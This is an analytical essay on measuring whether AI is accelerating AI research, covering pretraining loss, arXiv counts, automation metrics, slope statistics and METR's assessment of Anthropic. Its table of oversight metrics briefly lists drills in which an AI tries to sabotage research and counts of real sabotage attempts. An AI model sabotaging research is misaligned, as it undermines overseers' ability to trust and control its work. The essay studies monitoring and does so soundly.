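Another limitation is that the contest lists only successes. Nobody knows how many ideas people tried and discarded, so the contest can't show whether each new record takes more effort than the last. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, but the teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them. One of these agents found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The discovery may have taken little compute, or it may have been one success among thousands of failed runs. Future agents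 will be even harder to judge, because the winning code is public and may be in their training data.

The small size of the models also matters, for the reason Gundlach found. A trick that saves ten seconds on a 124-million-parameter model may be useless on one ten thousand times larger, and a method that helps only at large scale would never set a record. Some ideas do carry over. Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, began in the speedrun, and the makers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

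### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The speedrun measures the time taken to reach a fixed prediction error, whereas a record of pretraining loss measures how badly each new model predicts a fixed text. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the text. If a model gives the right tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77.

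OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of the work on modern AI is a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so the progress of those predictors is the key thing to track. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token:

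| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, with the bend in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first, which gives the sevenfold speed-up. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the result doesn't depend on an unreleased system.

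### What the sevenfold figure depends on

The figure is so high partly because the first line is nearly flat. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is more than three years of progress at the first line's rate of 0.022 a year. Then progress in pretraining almost stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. If loss had fallen steadily from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 roughly four years later, the rate would have been about 0.06 a year. The recent rate of 0.156 is 2.7 times that. OpenAI's base models have improved much faster in 2026, but the period before was unusually slow.

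The fit also assumes that equal drops in loss represent equal progress. Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. Other sensible scales give different speed-ups. Suppose loss falls from 0.95 to 0.88 at the old rate and then to 0.76 at the new one. If we convert loss to perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), the speed-up is 6.5-fold instead of 7.1-fold. If we instead assume that no model could get below 0.5, because some of the text is unpredictable, and measure how quickly the remaining gap shrinks, it is 9.3-fold. The acceleration would disappear only if a given drop in loss represented about a seventh as much progress at the new levels as at the old ones.

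OpenAI measured all of this on its own code. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said the code was their best test text because they know it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web. They joked that a model is its loss on the company's code. But newer models train with more emphasis on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that this could make their general progress look faster than it is.

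*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) tested how much the choice of text matters. Vladimir Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and a mixture of other writing, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed when he switched between them. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. OpenAI used one small dataset, while Ivanov combined three for each kind of text, and the correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's models may also have shifted towards code more than the open models did.

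A change in how models split text into tokens could also have distorted the older values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one set of tokens, and GPT-4o introduced a larger set. Suppose an old model splits a passage into 300 tokens with a total loss of 270, or 0.90 per token. If a new model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 270 longer tokens, its loss per token is 1.00, which looks worse. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may be missing from the chart, which would make the early line too flat and the later speed-up too large.

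The chart also doesn't show how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate better methods from bigger training runs. If older methods would have reached a new model's loss with the same compute, the improvement came only from a bigger training run.

gw, who attributes the bend to a backlog of research, suspects that a backlog of compute contributed too. If the compute available to OpenAI for pretraining tripled every year, as its overall compute spending does, while its training runs stayed the same size for two years, the company could afterwards have made them nine times larger at once. Suppose that steady scaling would have lowered loss by 0.05 a year. Two years without progress followed by a year of catching up would produce a fall of 0.15 in that last year. The three-year average would be exactly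 the same as with steady scaling, but a line fitted to the last year would be three times as steep as that average.

gw thinks the timing supports this explanation. Five or six months passed between the model released at the bend and GPT-6.2 Astra or a related internal model, which gw considers long enough for one or more larger training runs, since outsiders usually put the biggest runs at three to four months. Cotra and Denain's sevenfold figure is compatible with this account, because it describes how fast loss fell and not why.

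Loss also misses a lot of progress. Ivanov found that among open reasoning models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace came from something other than lower loss. The figure may differ for commercial models. METR has a related hypothesis for why OpenAI's losses show a bend that two capability indexes don't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), it is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. A reasoning model can improve by making better use of a long chain of thought, which doesn't lower its base model's loss.

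### Old results and new ones

The price of a result can only fall once some model has achieved it. In January 2025, no amount of money would have bought an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so there was no price to track. On a chart of falling prices, a laboratory that made last year's abilities ten times cheaper every year but never achieved anything new would appear to make extremely fast progress, while one that solved previously impossible problems at great expense would appear to make none.

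Savings can lead to new abilities if the method still works at a larger scale. After matching DeepSeek's model, Magic trained a larger one with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it beat every public open base model at predicting text. Magic estimates that reaching this level with the older methods would have cost over $100 million. But it had to train the larger model to find out whether its savings would carry over.

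Pretraining loss is different because it can fall below that of any earlier model. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one. Neither calculation shows what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

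## Counting how research is done

If AI makes research faster, researchers should finish more of it, so an obvious check is to count their papers. Many scientists post theirs on arXiv, a free online archive, before journal review. By its own count, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in the next two. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

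But the papers changed too. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense text written by AI. Splitting one study into three papers triples the count without adding any knowledge. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many weak papers. Some of the increase probably comes from faster research, but the total can't show how much.

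Counting discoveries instead of papers helps only a little. METR tried it in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and got different answers in different fields. Reports of software security flaws rose sharply in 2026. Mathematics probably sped up too, though METR found this hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but METR warns against treating this as a count of discoveries. Seven records of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. One was for the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013.

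The choice of what to count matters even within one field. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly reported software flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number known to have been used in attacks was only 10% higher. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second number may still rise. METR also notes that AI companies may be keeping their discoveries about algorithms secret. If so, public counts leave out much of the research that would show whether AI is speeding up its own development.

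### Fourteen measures of the process

Another approach is to look at how companies do their research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this. Some track how much of the work AI does, some track how fast AI improves, and some track oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Several metrics do more than one of these jobs:

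| What it tracks | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | Tests on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; researchers' use of time; headcount; uses of compute; capital share of spending; AI permissions |
| How fast AI improves | Tests on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; compute needed for a fixed result; staff surveys; headcount and spread of performance |
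| Oversight | Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams; drills in which an AI tries to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; researchers' use of time; defects in AI's work; real sabotage attempts; headcount; AI permissions |

Only one metric, the compute needed to reach a fixed result, measures the pace directly. Most of the others in the middle row would mainly show whether safety research is keeping up with other research. The list is therefore better at showing who does the research than how fast it goes, and a company could hand a lot of work to AI without speeding up much.

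### Changes with more than one cause

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power. As AI takes over work from people, this share should rise. A laboratory that spends $600 million on compute for research and $400 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it replaces $100 million of staff spending with $100 million of compute for AI agents, the share rises to 70%. But the share would also reach 70% if the laboratory instead spent another $333 million on a bigger training run, without giving AI any new work. More expensive chips or wasteful use of them would also raise the share.

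Chan and colleagues suggest checking how a company divides its compute. If agents are replacing staff, the extra money should go to running models rather than training them. But the division can also shift for unrelated reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips assigned to experiments on those models fell by 59% in the following week, while other models took up most of the freed capacity. Tracking only Astra experiments would have greatly overstated the drop in OpenAI's research.

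To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues propose software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into activities. They would consider it strong evidence of automation if researchers moved from writing code and running experiments to directing AI and checking its output. The same data would help settle how much time researchers spend coding, which Kwa had to assume when estimating researcher uplift. But time spent checking could also rise because the AI makes more mistakes. In METR's first trial, developers spent more of their time on prompts and checking, and the work took longer. A change in company priorities can also change how people spend their time, and the software can't record time spent thinking about a problem on a walk.

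OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, including time spent on dead ends, so the figure doesn't mean that agents did three times as much useful work as people. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but notes that its compute had grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

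A fall in headcount is the expected sign of automation, because a few researchers with good AI tools could do the work of many. But companies also shrink when money runs short or strategy changes. A rise may only mean that the company is growing, but a company might also hire more people as it automates, because AI can make the remaining human work more valuable. Toner and colleagues suggest looking at which people a company hires. A company that laid off junior engineers and hired scientists might expect AI to take over the engineering soon.

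Chan and colleagues would measure defects by randomly sampling AI's work, such as code, data analyses and records of training runs, and noting how closely people had reviewed each item. A rising share of faulty work could mean that AI is making more mistakes, that people can no longer review everything properly, or that they have become better at finding mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 pieces of code are faulty and the checks catch 40 of them, the measured rate is 4%. Better checks that catch 80 would raise it to 8%, although the code is no worse. People reported 36 security flaws in cURL, a common tool for transferring data, in the first half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. METR links most of the extra reports to AI, and the most likely explanation is a more thorough search rather than a sudden decline in the code.

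A permission list records what AI systems may do and which actions need a person's approval. Typical entries include changing the code that runs a product, starting a training run and releasing a model. If a company lets AI do more of these things alone, it is probably automating more, and any mistakes could do more damage. But the list can also grow because the company has written down what its staff already allowed, and it can stay the same while people stop reading what they approve. OpenAI's data on how people work with agents is useful because it records when people intervene. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

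### A task list for AI research

None of these metrics shows which parts of the research AI has taken over. Economists who study automation in other jobs often use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. Its descriptions are too vague for AI research. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost the entire job.

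Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping the company's public services stable. The team split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human help.

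Repeating the ratings every few months would show where automation is spreading. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. They are also ordinal, so an average rating would have unequal steps, like a benchmark score. The list could also become outdated. For instance, researchers write memos to share their findings, but AI systems might not need them, and might make progress by methods that don't resemble human research.

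OpenAI has used the list to sort the text its agents produce. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent can recommend an experiment in one paragraph and then write thousands of lines of code to run it, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made most of the plans.

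### Nine tasks out of ten

Even a perfect list wouldn't directly show how much faster research goes. Imagine a project with ten tasks that each take a person ten hours, one after another. AI does any task it takes over 100 times as fast:

| Tasks that AI does | Hours for the whole project | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
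| 10 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take a person ten hours, and AI can do a task 100 times faster. With nine tasks automated, the project takes 10.9 hours, and people spend ten of those on the last task. The project is then 9.2 times faster than before, and even an infinitely fast AI would only raise that to 10. If AI takes over the last task too, the project becomes 100 times faster, although the share of automated tasks only rises from 90% to 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that metrics could therefore show a lot of automation without much acceleration, and then change very little when the last bottleneck disappears.

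The speedup also depends on how long the last task takes. If it takes 50 of the original 100 hours, automating the other nine only doubles the speed. A laboratory that reports "90% of tasks automated" could therefore be working twice as fast or nine times as fast. Weighting each task by the time it used to take would remove this ambiguity, but it wouldn't show whether AI can do the last task.

### Four theories and the same data

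At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, experts often talked past each other because they had different theories of how automation would unfold. In an "explosion", AI does more and more of the work, each improvement helps produce the next, and research eventually goes a thousand times as fast. In a "fizzle", AI also takes over the work, but the extra research isn't productive enough to keep progress going. In the "Amdahl's law" theory, some tasks are hard to automate and slow down the rest. In the "expanding pie" theory, AI takes over the old tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

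People can explain the same observation with opposite theories. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. If AI takes over more tasks, the second person expects it to speed up work on the rest. The first may reply that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

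Would any of the metrics settle this? Capital share, agent hours and time spent directing AI should rise at first under all four theories, so they are little help. The task list and the compute needed for a fixed result are more promising, because the theories disagree about where they end up:

| Theory | Today's tasks that AI does | New tasks for people | Pace of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Eventually all | Few that last | Keeps rising |
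| Fizzle | Nearly all | Few | Rises at most briefly, then falls |
| Amdahl's law | Stops short of all | Few | Limited by the remaining tasks |
| Expanding pie | Eventually all | Keep appearing | Possibly fast |

New tasks are the best sign of an expanding pie, and Toner and colleagues include them among their indicators. Someone who expects an explosion could still argue that AI will soon do the new tasks too. Companies could test this by recording when each new task appears and when AI takes it over. The expanding-pie theory becomes less plausible if people keep each new task for a shorter time than the last, and more plausible if new tasks keep appearing and stay with people for years.

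Distinguishing an explosion from a fizzle requires a measure of pace, such as the compute needed for a fixed result, but the pace could rise for a while under both theories. Distinguishing an explosion from the bottleneck described by Amdahl's law is even harder, because a laboratory that has automated nine of its ten tasks looks the same under both until AI either manages the tenth or doesn't. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting strategy. Fast progress through the early stages would be some evidence that the later ones will also go quickly, but people who expect a bottleneck think those later stages will be different.

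The metrics may therefore resolve the disagreement only when little time is left to act on the answer. Most of them also measure automation that has already happened. If AI took over research quickly, for example, a company might stop relying on its human researchers well before it changed its hiring.

### Data that companies would rather keep

Companies hold nearly all the data. They already keep accounts and staff records, so capital share and headcount would be fairly easy to report. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures, for example by counting researchers on LinkedIn. But when Epoch AI tried to break down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Without that figure, outsiders can't properly calculate the company's capital share.

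Sharing the data can also harm a company. A breakdown of compute would show competitors how much compute the company has and which research it is prioritizing, and in 2024 many companies stopped publishing how much they used for pretraining. Defect rates could put off customers, and a detailed permission list might help an attacker find a weak point. Toner and colleagues add that companies have little reason to spend money on collecting such data. Those that do collect it may report it selectively to attract investors or avoid regulation.

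Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments or outside auditors, who might publish only totals for the whole industry. But an industry total could hide a rapid acceleration at one company, or rise just because the most automated company grew. Every company would also have to define tasks and defects in the same way. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally, but a strict legal duty to report might give their lawyers more say over what they share.

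People may also change their behaviour once a number has consequences. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expected members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October. That total can't show whether people were taking turns or more people were submitting. Avasthi objects that the limit ties the number of papers to how much time volunteer moderators have, not to how much science people do. If the limit eventually flattens the count, that won't mean research has stopped speeding up.

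AI companies could get around a metric in similar ways. If regulators acted once capital share passed a certain level, a company could charge its agents to a budget outside research. If regulators objected to AI starting training runs alone, the company could have a person approve every run within seconds. An auditor could look for this by checking how long approvals take and how often the person refuses, although a very reliable AI would also get few refusals.

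## Detecting an acceleration and finding its cause

Counts of papers, code and agent hours can't show by themselves that research has sped up, so analysts return to charts of what models can do. They have to decide, usually from a handful of models, whether the trend has really changed, and then work out why.

### A jump, a bend or noise

When a new model lands well above a company's old trend, the company may have started to improve its models faster, or it may have made a single leap. The score may also have been lucky. Suppose that a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on some index, and that it finishes a new one every three months (the numbers are invented). The table shows how far above the old trend its models would be in two cases:

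| Months since the change | After a single jump of 6 points | After the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 14 |

After six months, the two cases differ by one point. If scores are typically off by three points, nobody could tell the cases apart. After a year, they differ by eight points, which is much easier to see.

The uncertainty of a fitted slope follows from a short formula:

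standard error = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical error in a score, t is the date of each model in years, and t̄ is the average date. Models far from the average date count for much more than models near it, so a longer period helps more than extra models do. If s is three points and the pace has truly doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, an analyst would get these results from evenly spaced models:

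| Models since the change | Period | Standard error (points a year) | 95% range for the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | six months | 7.6 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 5 | one year | 3.8 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 9 | one year | 3.1 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 5 | two years | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

Data on five models from a six-month period isn't enough to rule out that the pace stayed the same. Adding four more models to a one-year record barely narrows the uncertainty range, while spreading five models over two years nearly halves it.

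These ranges are optimistic because they hold only if the analyst knows the old rate exactly and knows when it changed. An analyst who tries every possible date and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will find a bend even in pure noise. One common safeguard is to accept a bend only if it improves the fit by more than one would expect from an extra parameter alone. Another is to fit the curve to early data and check how well it predicts the later data.

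Anthropic had to judge a jump of this kind in the spring of 2026. It had fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, on its own capability index, the AECI. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put the model roughly five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above the line, well within the error. Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's frontier was moving, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so didn't move that frontier. Some readers still concluded from it that Mythos Preview had been a one-off.

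There were good reasons to suspect that the acceleration was a one-off. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. If Anthropic had used more training compute than its trend predicted, later models might return to a slower pace once compute was back on trend. Anthropic might also have optimised the model more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its score. Results from one model weren't enough to test either explanation.

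### Release dates and internal dates

A company can use a model for months before releasing it, so analysts also have to choose whether to date each model by its completion or its release. The choice affects the slope only if the delay between the two changes. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each scoring seven points higher than the last, and releases each one three months later. Either set of dates gives 14 points a year. But if safety testing delays the newest model's release by another three months, the last two releases are nine months apart, and the pace between them appears to drop to 9.3 points a year.

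Mixing the two kinds of date is worse because it can make a steady pace appear to double. If the analyst uses release dates for the old models and the internal date for the newest, the last two models seem to be three months apart instead of six.

METR's assessment of Anthropic included models that the company never released. Brinsa explains that METR could place them on the same timeline as the others by using the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees. These extra models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump.

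Internal dates are also better for studying causes. A model can start speeding up its makers' research as soon as they have it. An analyst who uses the release date might see progress pick up before the release and wrongly rule out the model as a cause.

### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration on four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML's programming tasks. It compared eight curves, ranging in speed from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Others included a line with one bend and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

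Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on the models that followed, then added one more data point and repeated. The main test was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI then checked whether leaving out any single model, or any tenth of the timeline, would change which curve ranked first.

It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress even if the models improve no faster. One version therefore filled in a value for every day between record-setting models, so that months with many releases counted no more than months with few. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

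Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the capability index, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, but its record is so short that a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

Three of the four measures agree, but those three aren't independent. The capability index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, and all three depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up on those kinds of tasks.

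The evidence is weaker on the shape of the acceleration, because several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on each measure. The shape matters a lot for forecasts. If the pace has risen from 10 to 20 points a year and stays there, progress over the next two years will total 40 points. If the pace keeps rising steadily, by 10 points a year every year, the total will be 60.

The cause is also uncertain. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. For this reason, Epoch AI calls its split between reasoning and other models imperfect. The analysis doesn't show that AI was speeding up research in 2024, because a new training method invented by people would produce the same acceleration.

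METR studied a later change. It measured Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025, against a baseline that starts in March 2024 and so includes the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's analysis covers only the first few months after October 2025, so it can't confirm METR's result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw measurements from the different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access to them.

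Anthropic could decline individual requests, though Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic also dropped a planned check from the assessment, on how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the check, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR took no payment for the work, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These disclosures reveal reasons METR might have been too kind to Anthropic, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had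 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The central measurement is METR's estimate that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as almost two years did before. The interval puts the equivalent between 18 months and nearly three years.

The whole interval is well above 1, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR varied the analysis, including its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic's pace hardly changed, to 2.9, which would mean it nearly tripled. This is the problem of unequal steps again, since most of these versions fitted the data about equally well and we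 can't tell from the data which one is right.

The interval also does not account for the choice of date for the bend. Anthropic's earlier straight line extended through Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it counted the first months after October 2025 as part of the old trend. A line that includes some of the faster period will be steeper, and any later speed-up measured against it will be smaller.

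Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This judgement is close to the AECI estimate, but it also draws on the interviews and internal data, much of which the public can't see. The published measurements alone are strong evidence that Anthropic sped up, but much weaker evidence that it sped up by a factor of two.

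METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The true speed-up could be larger if AI is closer to automating the research than it seems. It could be smaller if other factors contributed more, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and its models may be too closely fitted to them. Above all, METR is unsure how far scores on well-specified tasks reflect broader ability.

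### Why other companies' models lower the figure

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Models from other companies can change Anthropic's measured pace because the index fits all models jointly. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap.

A fit to Anthropic's models alone may understate how fast they improved before October 2025, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. If the later rate is right, the earlier rate would have to be about 36% higher than the fit suggests to bring the estimated speed-up from 1.9 down to 1.4. In that case, 1.4 would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

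Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. Suppose one of its older models scores 50% on an old benchmark, and a newer one scores 50% on a new benchmark that is really three units harder, so Anthropic has gained three units. If other companies have trained specifically for the new benchmark, their high scores will make it look only two units harder. The joint fit would then underestimate Anthropic's gain as two units, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth than 1.4.

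*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its own benchmarks. Outsiders could test this by comparing models on new tasks that no developer has seen. If Anthropic's models lose less of their advantage on such tasks than other companies' models do, that would be evidence for the higher figure.

A speedup of 1.4 would mean that Anthropic now makes about 17 months of progress at its old pace each year, which is far from double, while 1.9 would mean that its pace has almost doubled.

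### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI may not be the cause. METR was confident in ruling out one other explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. The earlier pace already reflected rapid growth in compute, so compute could explain a change in pace only if that growth had changed, and METR found no change large enough.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI's help. Both may be right about their own part of the company. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was then getting gains from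 reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got earlier.

By October 2026, METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but this estimate was subjective. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR therefore credited AI mainly with helping people work faster.

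The 80% is also ambiguous, because its meaning depends on whether the causes add or multiply. If progress has doubled from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2 and the causes add, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. But causes can also multiply, as when better tools make each member of a larger staff more productive. The shares then apply to the logarithm of the speed-up, and AI alone would have made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast. The other causes would have contributed the remaining 2^0.2, or about 1.15, since 1.74 × 1.15 is about 2.

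Someone might instead ask how much faster progress is than it would be today without AI. If the causes multiply, the answer is still 1.74. If they add, taking away AI leaves a rate of 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is only 1.67. The same calculations for other possible speed-ups give:

| Total speed-up | From AI alone, if causes add | From AI alone, if causes multiply | Compared with no AI today, if causes add |
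|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

The choice of method matters much less than the uncertainty in the total speedup. But in every column, if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, it has not doubled progress by itself. For AI alone to double progress, the total speedup would have to be between 2.25x and 2.67x, depending on the method.

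We can also test the estimate by asking how much AI would have to help researchers to produce such an acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, worked this out for a doubling of the rate of progress. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If methods supplied two-thirds of the old rate and compute's contribution has not changed, methods now have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If methods supplied half, they have to improve three times as fast.

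Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and this compute grows no faster than before, researchers' effective work has to rise by the square of that figure, a factor of four to nine. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace.

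A tenfold gain is much larger than the researcher uplift people were estimating a few months earlier. Kwa's best guess in July, based on Anthropic's code output, was about 2.5. In Cotra's model, where methods supplied two-thirds of the old rate of progress, an uplift of 2.5 would speed up improvements in methods by a factor of about 1.6 and overall progress by only 1.4. To speed up overall progress by 1.8, AI would need to raise researchers' output almost fivefold, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

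Several things could explain this gap. AI may have become much more helpful between the spring, when Anthropic counted the code, and October. Hiring and other factors may have contributed more than METR thinks. Researchers' work may matter more, relative to compute, than Cotra assumed. Or the true speed-up may be nearer 1.4, which would need no special explanation. Cotra notes that the figure of ten is close to the 12 that staff gave in the Slack polls, but staff were probably answering about their present tasks.

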